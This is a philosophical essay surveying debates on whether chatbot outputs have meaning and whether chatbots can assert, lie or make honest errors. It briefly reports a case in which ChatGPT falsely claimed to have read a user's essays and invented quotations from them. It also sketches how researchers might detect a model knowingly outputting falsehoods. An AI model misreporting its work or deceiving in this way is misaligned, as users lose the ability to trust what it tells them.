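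Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants at a picnic forming a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. He has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. The ants haven't said anything, although an onlooker can read a sentence into their pattern. Luke's words mean something definite whether or not anyone interprets them.

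The ants show that a pattern can look like a sentence without being one. They don't show what else a sentence needs, because they lack everything it might need. They intend nothing, they have never encountered English, and nothing connects their pattern to Peano. A language model is a harder case because, although it may have no intentions, it learned from text that people wrote, including people who have been to Chad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* presents Putnam's own lesson as the requirement that a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them. Philosophers who think that models' outputs are meaningless put more weight on the missing intention.

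### The argument from missing intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that a language model's words have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires whoever produces the words to have certain intentions, and language models lack them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the importance of intentions with ambiguity. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing she has seen an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They find the same dependence in pronouns. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" could be either woman, and only the speaker's intention seems to settle which.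 "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if she is comparing him with people in general.

Some sentences contain no such difficulties, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a general argument. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could give the same marks different meanings. Conventions select among these meanings, but they differ between communities. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada. On their account, the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. But she can't make a word mean whatever she likes, because she must have some reason to think her audience could recognise her intention.

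Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that these intentions can be implicit, so even a child asking for milk can have them. A competent speaker has concepts that correspond to the words she understands, including one for the animal called a bat and another for the bat used in sports. If her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about the animal, even if she could never describe that intention.

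They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions:

- Software splits text into tokens in a way that makes processing efficient, and the tokens often don't match units of meaning. The token for "bat" has the same number whether the text is about animals or cricket.
- The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans. Nothing in its vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it, indicates that the data are language.
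- Training teaches the network to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens occur together.
- If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she recalls what she believes about the F train and chooses words to express it. A model picks each token partly at random, from candidates that need not express the same proposition.

The point about "bat" is true only where text enters the network. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each token starts with a generic vector, which the network adjusts layer by layer based on the surrounding tokens. "Bat" can therefore have one vector in a sentence about cricket and another in a sentence about caves. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite experimental evidence that models distinguish word senses in this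 way. They also point out that human listeners have to find words in a continuous stream of sound, where "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it". So we can't infer much about whether a model ends up with words from the fact that its input isn't neatly divided into them.

The argument from training is also weaker than it looks. Millière and Buckner warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, it does nothing else. The training objective shaped the model but doesn't fully describe what it learned to do.

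These replies don't show that a model intends anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept that a network distinguishes the two kinds of bat and still say that its vectors, like marks on paper, could be interpreted in endless ways. But the same seems true of the electrical activity in Sita's brain by itself. Something else must connect that activity to bats, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would need to show that a model can't have it.

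They also have to explain why meaningless text is so useful. They argue that readers give it an "ersatz meaning" by pretending, in effect, that a competent English speaker produced it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On their view, there is no fact about whether "bat" in this output means the animal or the sports equipment. But the output is relevant to her question only if she takes it to mean the animal, and is absurd otherwise. She adopts the interpretation that is more likely to teach her something, and gains a true belief.

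### A game of make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also accepts that outputs are literally meaningless, and develops the idea of pretence into a theory. Besides chatbots' lack of intentions, Mallory cites arguments that they lack the right causal links to things in the world and don't follow conventions. On David Lewis's account, for example, someone follows a convention only if she could have done otherwise, and a program can do only what its programming determines. Yet a person who asks Apple's Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has in some sense learned something. Mallory wants a theory that allows for this and fits how people use chatbots.

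The theory comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton. Players in a game of make-believe are supposed to imagine certain things, and a prop is an object whose real properties help determine what those things are. The prop need not have been made for that purpose. An actor playing Brutus could stab Caesar with a banana, for example. Walton also imagined cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears, and he thought people could read and enjoy it as a story. For Mallory, a chatbot's text is also a prop, and the user is supposed to imagine that a character has told her something or asked her a question.

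People can play such games to find out about the real world. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine Italy as a boot, but she learns where a real town is. Mallory compares chatbots with pocket calculators. A calculator doesn't know what numerals are, but its user treats the marks on its display as an answer, and she can trust them because they correspond systematically to the results of arithmetic. People can also play a question-and-answer game with a Ouija board, but nobody gains knowledge by consulting a spirit through it. Whether a chatbot deserves the kind of trust a calculator does depends on its design and training data.

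Mallory's main argument is that chatbot users are more likely to be pretending than suffering from mass delusion. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that could imitate a psychotherapist, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum concluded that such programs could cause delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory replies that if the secretary had really believed she was talking to a new form of life, she would presumably have had qualms about anyone switching it off at night. To Mallory, she seems more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

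This account of the secretary is convincing, but it leaves out a third possibility. A passenger who reads on an automatic station sign that her train is late can take the words in their ordinary sense without imagining an announcer or believing in one. Chatbot users may do the same, and they would be deluded only if the words had no such sense, which is the point in dispute. Stone and Stojnić report the conventional view that systems like this sign inherit meaning from their designers, who decided what each message would convey. The designers of a calculator likewise decided what its numerals would stand for, but nobody at an AI company decided what a chatbot's sentence about Chad would convey.

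### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof, and Luke repeats the claim in a message. His message is about Peano, and it is false. If "Peano" referred to whoever best fitted Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. So something other than Luke's beliefs must connect the name to Peano. According to Saul Kripke, that connection is a historical chain in which people gave a man a name and others learned it from them, eventually including Luke.

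Speakers also rely on experts. Putnam observed that many people can't tell elms from beeches. If one of these people points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she says something false, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

A common objection to the idea that models' words refer to anything is that a model receives only strings of symbols, and the form of a symbol doesn't determine what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen draw on externalism to reply that the strings have histories linking them to people and places, and that these histories can fix reference even for someone who doesn't know them. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through a screen of text. If he learned to write messages about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. Izzy is human and presumably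 has intentions, so his case shows only that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference.

Mandelkern and Linzen think the crucial question is whether a model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" to refer to Peano. They take its ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does, but don't claim to settle the matter. Kripke himself thought that a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the people she learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen say that any such intention must be simple enough for a child to have, and they leave open whether models can have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that speakers can refer to things they know nothing about, but reply that a general intention to follow the community's usage would not determine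 which of the two kinds of bat a speaker means.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, don't require the intention. In a passage that Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, they propose that a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, and if a famous boxer were the dominant source of what a model has stored under that name, an output telling another Muhammad his credit score would be about the boxer. This assumes that the model stores everything about people with that name in a single vector, which is doubtful because context adjusts the vectors. It is harder to answer their other objection, that a causal source alone can't be enough for reference because most effects don't represent their causes.

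Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that a model's outputs might inherit meaning the way photocopies do. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this about photocopies because the copier preserves a text whose meaning came from Rachel Carson's intentions. But a chatbot that outputs a new sentence has no single original to preserve.

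### What slips of the tongue show

Stone and Stojnić set out the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbots' text is meaningful, text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. In later work, Cappelen and Dever reject the third, holding that ChatGPT does have intentions, as part of their case for treating it as a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić reject the second because they think meaning doesn't depend on intentions, even in human speech.

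Their best evidence comes from slips. A woman who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae instead says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has said something false, not meaningless, and would lose the point in a trivia contest, even though she never intended to say "rats". In another example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

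If the woman's intention doesn't determine that her word is "rats", something else must. Psychologists who study speech describe a mental lexicon in which a concept activates the entry for a word, and the activation spreads to related entries. The most active entry then shapes what the speaker says. Stone and Stojnić hold that the word she utters is the one whose entry was most active, and that a chain of earlier speakers connects this entry to the word's origin. The "racket" used in tennis goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" meaning noise is a separate word that began as an imitation of a sound.

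Stone and Stojnić argue that models select words in a way comparable to how speakers do. During training, a model's representations of "racket" near "serve" become different from those near "din", because separating them improves its predictions. These representations then influence which tokens the model produces. A wave that leaves the letters of "Spain" on a beach, by contrast, doesn't select a word. In their view, a word that a speaker or a model selects carries its conventional meaning. They compare a chess program, whose outputs count as moves although it doesn't intentionally follow the rules of chess.

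This theory can also explain Sita's mistake about the bat. The entry selected was the one for the animal, so her statement is false, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye say. Her case therefore doesn't favour either theory. The slip about rats does distinguish them, because most people judge what the woman said by the word selected, not the one she intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that she still had a general intention to speak English, which gave "rats" its usual meaning. But that would be a much weaker requirement than the one they defend, and it is less clear that a model fails to meet it.

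Words whose meaning shifts with context are more difficult for Stone and Stojnić. They argue that rules of language, rather than the speaker's intentions, determine which person a pronoun picks out. As evidence, they use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers find this sentence odd because they connect "her" with Reagan, who occupies the same position in the first half, even though Thatcher would make perfect sense. Learning that the speaker meant Thatcher doesn't remove the oddity. This is good evidence for a rule about parallel sentences, but much more would be needed to show that rules also determine whom Malik is being compared with when someone calls him tall.

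Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics of chatbots must assume that outputs have meanings. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which ChatGPT output "I am actually reading them—every word" about essays it hadn't retrieved, along with quotations she had never written. Calling this output false assumes that it means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could instead describe it as text that readers will naturally interpret as a falsehood. That description is clumsy, as Stone and Stojnić complain, but it could still be correct, so this argument is weaker than the one from slips.

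### One false output, five accounts

The accounts disagree about the status of a chatbot's output "Moundou is the capital of Chad":

| Account | Source of the meaning | Status of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | None, though readers attribute an ersatz meaning | Neither true nor false |
| Mallory | None literally, only a game of make-believe | False only in the fiction |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | The words' history in a speech community | False, if the model belongs to the community |
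| Cappelen and Dever | The dominant causal source of the information in training | False |
| Stone and Stojnić | The selection of words that have a history and a conventional meaning | False |

"Chad" is also a man's name, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that nothing about the model makes the word refer to the country in its output. A pupil who has just asked about the country will still read it that way. If she trusts the output, she will believe that Moundou is Chad's capital, and her belief will be literally false even if the text on her screen wasn't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation.

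On Mallory's account, the fiction includes the real Chad, just as the Sherlock Holmes stories include the real Baker Street. The fictional character has therefore made a false claim about a real country, whose capital is N'Djamena. If the pupil tells a friend "The chatbot says the capital is Moundou", her report is also literally false, because the chatbot hasn't said anything. Her friend can still extract the claim about Chad, which is false outside the fiction too.

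On the other three accounts, the output's truth depends partly on people, since people gave "Moundou" its reference. If English speakers had always used the two cities' names the other way round, "Moundou is the capital of Chad" would be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a more general version of this thought experiment against Lederman and Mahowald. Suppose a community spoke a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, and its text had the same statistics as English text. A model trained on that text would plausibly produce exactly the same outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models are not sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

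An externalist would say that two models' outputs can match but differ in meaning. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid people call "water" is made of XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, the two populations can have the same beliefs about "water" and still refer to different liquids. Likewise, if two identical models learned from communities that use the name "Moundou" for different cities, they could output the same sentence about Moundou and only one output might be true.

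On this account, a reader who knows the answer has no special role. A geographer and a pupil who has never heard of N'Djamena share the language that makes the output a sentence about Chad, and the geographer's knowledge adds nothing to its meaning. The community can also give a sentence meaning without knowing whether it is true. English speakers understand the sentence about the coins in the till even though nobody has counted them.

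Even ersatz meaning requires only a reader who understands English, and she need not know any African geography. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument succeeds, the output's meaning depends on an interpreter, which is much less than the evaluator-relative view needs. The output on the unread screen would also not be false. The slips of the tongue are evidence against that result, because they show that words can keep their public meaning even when the speaker didn't intend to use them. But the people who make these slips already speak the language, and it remains unproven whether a model selects words in a similar enough way.

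## Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Even if "Moundou is the capital of Chad" on a chatbot's screen means what it appears to mean, and is false, it's possible that nobody has asserted it. A quizmaster who reads out the same sentence as one of the options asserts nothing. J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, distinguished uttering words with a certain meaning from what the speaker does in uttering them, such as stating, asking or warning. He called the latter illocutionary acts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Lies and honest errors are both assertions, so a chatbot that can't assert anything can't make either.

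### The case for chatbot assertion

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously, though they don't consider them conclusive. One concerns what chatbots are for. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that a base model's outputs don't have the function of describing anything, but that developers may give them that function by fine-tuning the model for correctness or for agreement with sources. People also keep using chatbots because the outputs are informative often enough. This fits the many accounts on which an assertion aims at truth or presents a proposition as true. But even an out-of-date label on a bottle presents something as true in a weak sense, and a thermometer also has the function of informing people.

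Besides stating things, chatbots also seem to quote, warn and tell stories. A user who asks for a story set in an invented Chad can't complain if it makes Moundou the capital, but she can if she asked what the capital of Chad is and got the same sentence. People who worry about hallucinations rely on this contrast, because by "hallucinations" they mean falsehoods that a chatbot presents as fact. The user may draw some of the contrast herself, but part of it is in the system. If she asks after the story whether Moundou is really the capital, a good chatbot will output that it isn't.

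The remaining reason is behaviour. We expect a person who asserts something to defend it when challenged, explain her grounds, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and take it back if it turns out to be unsupported. Chatbots do all this imperfectly, while clocks and recorded announcements don't do it at all. Some philosophers doubt that such behaviour shows much. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots output apologies because they echo the kinds of things people say, and that there are reasons to think they can't really apologise. The same doubt applies when a chatbot says "I was wrong, it's N'Djamena". But an apology is supposed to express remorse and repair trust, while a retraction only withdraws a claim, so a chatbot might be able to retract without being able to apologise. A better test is whether it withdraws false claims when a user supplies good evidence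 and keeps true ones when she objects without any.

### Understanding, attitudes and other minds

A speaker has to understand a sentence to assert it, and those who deny that chatbots can assert anything doubt that chatbots understand the sentences they produce. A system that has only processed text may track which words occur with "red" or "sad" without understanding either word. Williams and Bayne reply that understanding comes in degrees. A person blind from birth can partly grasp "red" from what others say about it, and understanding concepts such as addition or gene depends more on knowing what follows from them than on sensory experience. Most leading systems also process images and sound. The reply works well for "Moundou is the capital of Chad", because people rarely learn what a capital is by looking at one.

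Another objection is that chatbots lack the right attitudes. In an abstract for a PT-AI conference on the philosophy of AI (*Posters I Abstracts*), Daniel Bracker, René van Woudenberg and Christopher Ranalli deny that ChatGPT can assert or promise, and say that it lacks knowledge, belief and intention. On many accounts, an asserter must intend to say what she says and at least be capable of believing or disbelieving it. Williams and Bayne answer that belief may be partial too, and that experimenters have found internal states in models that resemble beliefs in some respects.

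For intentions, they cite Todd and colleagues (2023), who found patterns of activity inside models that stand for a task, such as naming the capital of a country. The researchers could start or interrupt the task across a wide range of texts by intervening on these patterns. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas an intention is supposed to make the world match it, and these patterns steer what the model does without recording facts about the world. They are something like a plan to name a capital, but an intention to tell somebody which city is the capital would involve a good deal more.

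Grice's account of assertion is more demanding, since the speaker must also intend the hearer to recognise her intention. On Stalnaker's account, she must keep track of what the parties to the conversation take for granted. Both seem to require theory of mind, the ability to think about what other people think. Williams and Bayne concede that models' performance on tests of this ability was brittle, though the studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024 and tested models that are now well out of date. Their better reply is that the requirement may be too demanding even for people. Children under three arguably can't form thoughts of this kind about other people's thoughts, and adults in conversation often rely on cruder rules of thumb. If a hurried "The bus has gone" counts as an assertion, that is a reason to doubt that assertion requires three interlocking intentions.

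### Norms, sanctions and a thermometer

On Williamson's view, assertion is defined by a norm, so a speaker can assert only if that norm applies to her. Critics say that the norms of assertion don't apply to chatbots. If norms apply only to speakers who understand them or commit to them, this objection reduces to the objections about understanding and attitudes, and the same replies are available. Williams and Bayne add that a system whose behaviour largely fits the norms may encode them implicitly, which is all that some philosophers require of people. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, by Monti, follows Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication and argues that a chatbot adapts its behaviour to what the user types, but a proper communicative agent must also reflect on norms and adjust its conduct in light of them.

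Norms can also be in force because other people enforce them. Schlangen (2025) says in the slides for a talk that something isn't a commitment if breaking it can't have consequences. The consequences he has in mind range from mild annoyance to loss of status or freedom.

Butlin and Viebahn develop this idea into a precise requirement. An asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. They hold that sanctioning a speaker requires three things:

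- Hearers keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Fine-tuning on human ratings may also make a model sensitive to this tracking, because raters' judgments of its credibility shape its later output. But according to Butlin and Viebahn, losing credibility is not in any sense bad for the model.

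Butlin and Viebahn explain why this matters with the example of a thermometer that has a button people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to them, but few of us would say that it asserts that the room is at 20 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it. Butlin and Viebahn think this is because the thermometer has no interests. To have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its environment, and they see little reason to think that current models do either. Training changes a network's parameters after a bad answer, much as recalibration changes the thermometer, and neither change leaves the system worse off.

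Some people also have little to lose. A dying man who leaves an anonymous note saying where he buried the money can't be punished for it, yet he has surely asserted something. The requirement that a speaker be open to sanction survives his case if it concerns the kind of being he is, since others could have sanctioned him earlier in his life. It is harder to see why a stake in one's reputation should affect whether one has made a claim, rather than whether others should believe it. The best answer is Peirce's, that making a claim is itself taking on a liability.

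### Bernard Williams's machine

In "Deciding to Believe", an essay in *Problems of the Self* (1973), Bernard Williams considered a machine that holds information and prints it out in sentences. He first described it as making assertions, then said that the word belonged in "heavy scare-quotes". Our concept of assertion, he argued, is tied to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". The argument has four steps:

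1. An assertion is the kind of act that can be sincere or insincere.
2. It can be either only if the speaker's words can come apart from her beliefs, and she decides whether they do.
3. Whatever the machine holds goes straight to the printer, and it can't print anything else.
4. So nothing it prints is sincere or insincere, and it asserts only in an impoverished sense.

According to this argument, a chatbot writes in English but asserts nothing, because it can no more be insincere than a fuel gauge can. The argument requires only the ability to be insincere, so a witness who has never lied still asserts what she says in court, because she could have said something she didn't believe.

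Bernard Williams holds that a speaker who couldn't have been insincere can't be sincere either. If he is right, a machine that can't lie also can't make an honest mistake, and its false output is like a wrong reading on a gauge. That would rule out the common view that chatbots can't lie but do make honest mistakes.

The fact that a chatbot can contradict its other outputs doesn't by itself answer the argument. If a teacher asks for wrong answers to a quiz question about the capital of Chad, the chatbot may offer Moundou, but it doesn't assert this any more than the quizmaster does. Sampling can also produce Moundou by chance, even when the network gives N'Djamena a much higher probability.

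Better evidence would come from a chatbot answering a straightforward question. Researchers would have to find an internal state that represents N'Djamena as Chad's capital and functions in some ways like a belief, for instance by steering answers to related questions. They would then have to show that this state persists while the model outputs Moundou, and that something else in the model, such as an aim that the falsehood serves, explains the output. If they removed the aim, the model should output N'Djamena.

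The evidence would be stronger if nobody had told the model to answer falsely. An engineer could fit Bernard Williams's machine with a switch that reverses everything it prints. Its printouts would then contradict its information, but the engineer would have made that decision. A model that outputs falsehoods only where they further its task, without being instructed to, comes closer to deciding. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings decide anything won't accept this evidence, but that objection is about consciousness and would apply even to a machine that could print something other than the information it holds.

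### What a cooperative speaker is owed

A defender of chatbots might concede all this about belief and decision but say that it doesn't matter to the audience. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it, but not when a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. Passengers seem to learn from both in the same way. Calling the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion" instead seems to make little difference.

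Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies that the audience doesn't learn in the same way, because human speakers normally pass on knowledge by cooperating. On Grice's account of conversation, a cooperative speaker is informative, relevant and clear, and says what she has grounds for, because she takes her listener's purpose into account. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect. He adapts it from Stephen Darwall, who describes respect as a disposition to give something its proper weight in deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. (A boxer can respect an opponent's left hook in this sense.) The argument then runs:

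1. Being a cooperative speaker requires discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that paradigmatically successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models can't assert.

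Almotahari supports the claim that models lack this respect by asking what we owe them. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, someone who benefits from a partner's respect without returning it is free-riding, so we owe respect to partners who respect us. Suppose a man at a station asks a stranger who looks lost whether she needs help finding something. When she says yes and starts to explain, he says he was only curious and wishes her luck. He has treated her badly, as he would if he walked away while she was speaking. But someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still responding owes it no apology. If the chatbot had discursive respect for its user, the user would owe it respect in return, so Almotahari concludes that it has none.

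Almotahari says that calling the chatbot's attitude "quasi-respect" doesn't help, because anything that played the same role in conversation would create the same obligation. He compares some users' feeling that they should be polite to chatbots with the unease players feel about hurting a virtual dog, though they know it isn't a dog. His tentative explanation of why we owe models nothing is that disrespect can't hurt them the way it can hurt a person, by making the person feel small.

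On this account, liars can assert even though they aren't cooperative, because they exploit the ability that cooperative speakers use and pass themselves off as trustworthy. Very young children are a harder case. Almotahari says that adults manage conversations with them and don't expect equal treatment in return, so children pass on knowledge in a different way. He allows that children make assertions in the everyday sense, but he reserves the word for speech that transmits knowledge directly as part of a joint inquiry.

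The argument's weak point is the inference from what we owe a chatbot to what it can do. I owe an apology only to someone I could wrong, but helping someone find the right answer requires only a disposition to get things right for her. A system might have that disposition without having any interests, and closing the tab would then wrong nobody even though the system had been cooperating. Almotahari would reply that this disposition isn't the respect people rely on in conversation. But Freiman and Miller asked whether passengers need to rely on anything more, and we can't answer that from the closed-tab example. The example is better evidence that models have nothing at stake, which Butlin and Viebahn also think.

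Almotahari also raises a doubt about meaning. Michael Dummett observed that someone who could sort finished chess games into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, wouldn't understand what winning is. Similarly, someone who could sort English sentences into true and false, but didn't know that speakers aim to assert true ones, wouldn't understand truth. Almotahari asks how models could understand what it is for a sentence to be true, or what the sentence means, if they can't regulate assertions by that aim. He also concludes that models don't belong to any linguistic community, which would undermine Mandelkern and Linzen's case that models' words refer. But he presents the doubt about meaning as a challenge, not a proof, and it has the same weakness as the argument about respect.

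### Speaking for somebody else

Perhaps someone else makes the assertion through the chatbot. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that ultimate responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for a bag of flour, and the request she makes there is his. Such speech is proxy assertion when it presents a proposition as true on another party's behalf.

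Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a more promising case for machine assertion. A police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses each one. If the system fines a driver whose car was in the garage all day, the department has made a false claim about her. That is an honest error if its officers trusted the system. If they knew it often misread number plates and kept using it, the claim comes closer to a lie, although nobody believed this particular fine was mistaken.

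The trouble with extending this to an ordinary chatbot is that it has no obvious principal, the party on whose behalf it speaks. When a loudspeaker plays "Please mind the gap", someone chose the words. When Apple's Siri reads out a text message from a user's brother, the brother wrote it. Nobody chose the sentence about Moundou or had any view about it. The company could adopt a policy of endorsing all its chatbot's outputs, but unless it does, its general responsibility for the product doesn't make it the speaker. (Courts may still hold a company liable, just as they may make a man pay for a bite that his dog inflicted.)

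Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, accept that there may be nobody to fill the role. Following Brandom, they argue that asserting is an action the speaker must answer for, and that only moral agents can do so. In their view, a machine's outputs can justify a belief only where someone accepts responsibility for them. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that the commitments people make in speech are owed to particular speakers. If so, a company that answers for its chatbot in general may still not have made a commitment to the user who asked about Chad.

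Butlin and Viebahn see a difficulty even where there is a principal. A press officer who reads out her employer's statement is just a conduit. If she answers reporters' questions in her own words, she makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and reporters can blame her if she gets it wrong. A chatbot that composes new sentences looks more like the press officer answering questions, but that role requires the abilities in dispute. Treating the chatbot as a conduit avoids this problem but ignores what sets chatbots apart from simpler machines. Chirag Arora's version of the proxy view counts talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions, which Williams and Bayne take as a sign that it misses something.

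The proxy view works best when the principal is the user. Suppose a student gets a chatbot to write her essay, and it includes the false claim that Moundou is the capital of Chad. She asserts that claim when she hands the essay in. If she believed it, she made an honest error, and if she noticed the mistake and left it in to mislead the examiner, she lied.

### Toddlers and proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think it is a mistake to look for a definite asserter, because the ability to assert develops gradually. An infant who takes a few hesitant steps is somewhere between a crawler and a walker. Similarly, when a toddler is asked what she did today and answers "Zoo!", it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may have a confused idea of what a zoo is and little sense of what her listener knows, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust way. But she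 can learn from corrections such as "That's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros", and experiments suggest that young children have a rudimentary grasp of the norms of assertion.

Williams and Bayne call such a speaker a proto-asserter because she has only some of the features of assertion, or has them in a limited form. They put chatbots in the same category. A chatbot may understand many words better than a toddler does, and it is far better at defending a claim, but they suspect that toddlers are closer to full assertion.

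Green and Michel object that speech acts don't come in degrees, since nobody can partly bet or partly promise. The two views may be compatible, because the ability to assert might grow by degrees even if every utterance either is an assertion or isn't. A child likewise learns chess gradually, though each move she makes is either legal or not. This would still leave open whether a given chatbot output is an assertion.

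The self-cleaning thermometer is a harder case. Its function is to inform people, they keep track of its accuracy, and it responds to their corrections. It therefore has some features of assertion, and if these were enough to make it a proto-asserter, the category would be trivial. Williams and Bayne reply that it lacks many other features. It can't defend or explain a reading, it doesn't switch between stating and storytelling, and it has little if any understanding. If an engineer added all these, they say, we would be less confident in denying that it is even a proto-asserter.

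This is a good reply to Butlin and Viebahn. Their thermometer lacks so much besides interests that our reluctance to call it an asserter can't show that interests are what matters. Putnam's ant likewise lacked too much to show what a drawing needs. The reply is weaker as a defence of proto-assertion, because it leaves open which features a proto-asserter must have, and how many. The comparison with toddlers also makes the category look more natural than it is. We call a toddler's steps the beginnings of walking partly because she will go on to walk, but a finished model won't develop any further.

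### Whether the theories are too human

All these verdicts rely on theories that philosophers built for human speakers. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever call such theories parochial and too anthropocentric. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary system that scores loan applicants. If its output means that an applicant named Lucie is a high risk, does the system also assert that she is?

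According to Scott Soames, a person can represent something as having a property without being committed to its having that property, since she can imagine a red wall without judging that the wall is red. Peter Hanks thinks that attributing a property to something does involve commitment, because the attribution is correct or incorrect depending on whether the thing has the property. If Hanks is right, a system that represents Lucie as a high risk thereby commits itself. But Hanks has to explain Frege's conditionals, in which a speaker seems to attribute something to Moundou without committing herself to it.

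Cappelen and Dever predict that philosophers who strip out the merely human features of existing theories will find a notion of assertion that fits machines. They suggest looking for one that maximises what audiences come to know, which makes the knowledge norm attractive. They don't develop the theory, partly because one of them doubts that assertion is a useful category and the other is sympathetic to Hanks. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton also worries that theories modelled on human speakers fit artificial systems poorly.

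Williams and Bayne doubt that a revised theory will succeed, since somebody would have to build it and show that it is better than the existing ones. The charge has force against the intentions Grice requires of speakers, which may be too demanding even for human adults. It has less force against the requirement that others can hold speakers to what they said, which explains why people bother to distinguish assertions from guesses, jokes and quiz options. A theory without that requirement might include chatbots only by describing something other than assertion.

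### Who lied or erred

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Chad, it outputs "Moundou is the capital of Chad", and nobody at the company has seen the sentence. If the user trusts it and tells a friend, she makes an honest error of her own on any of these positions. They disagree about whether anyone had lied or erred before that:

| Position | Who asserted it | Who, if anyone, lied or erred |
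|---|---|---|
| Chatbots can assert in full | The chatbot | The chatbot: it erred if it believed the sentence and lied if it believed it false |
| Bernard Williams, if the chatbot can print only what it holds | Nobody | Nobody; the output is like a wrong reading on a gauge |
| Butlin and Viebahn | Nobody | Nobody; the output failed in its function of informing |
| Almotahari | Nobody, in his narrow sense of the word | Nobody; the output is an unreliable signal |
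| Sparrow et al. | Nobody, unless people accept responsibility for the output | Only people who accepted responsibility, depending on what they believed |
| Proxy assertion | The principal, if there is one | The principal, depending on what it believed; otherwise nobody |
| Proto-assertion (Williams and Bayne) | The chatbot, to a limited degree | The chatbot at most, in a sense that falls short of full error or lying |
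| Fictionalism (Mallory) | A character in a game of make-believe | Only the character, within the fiction |
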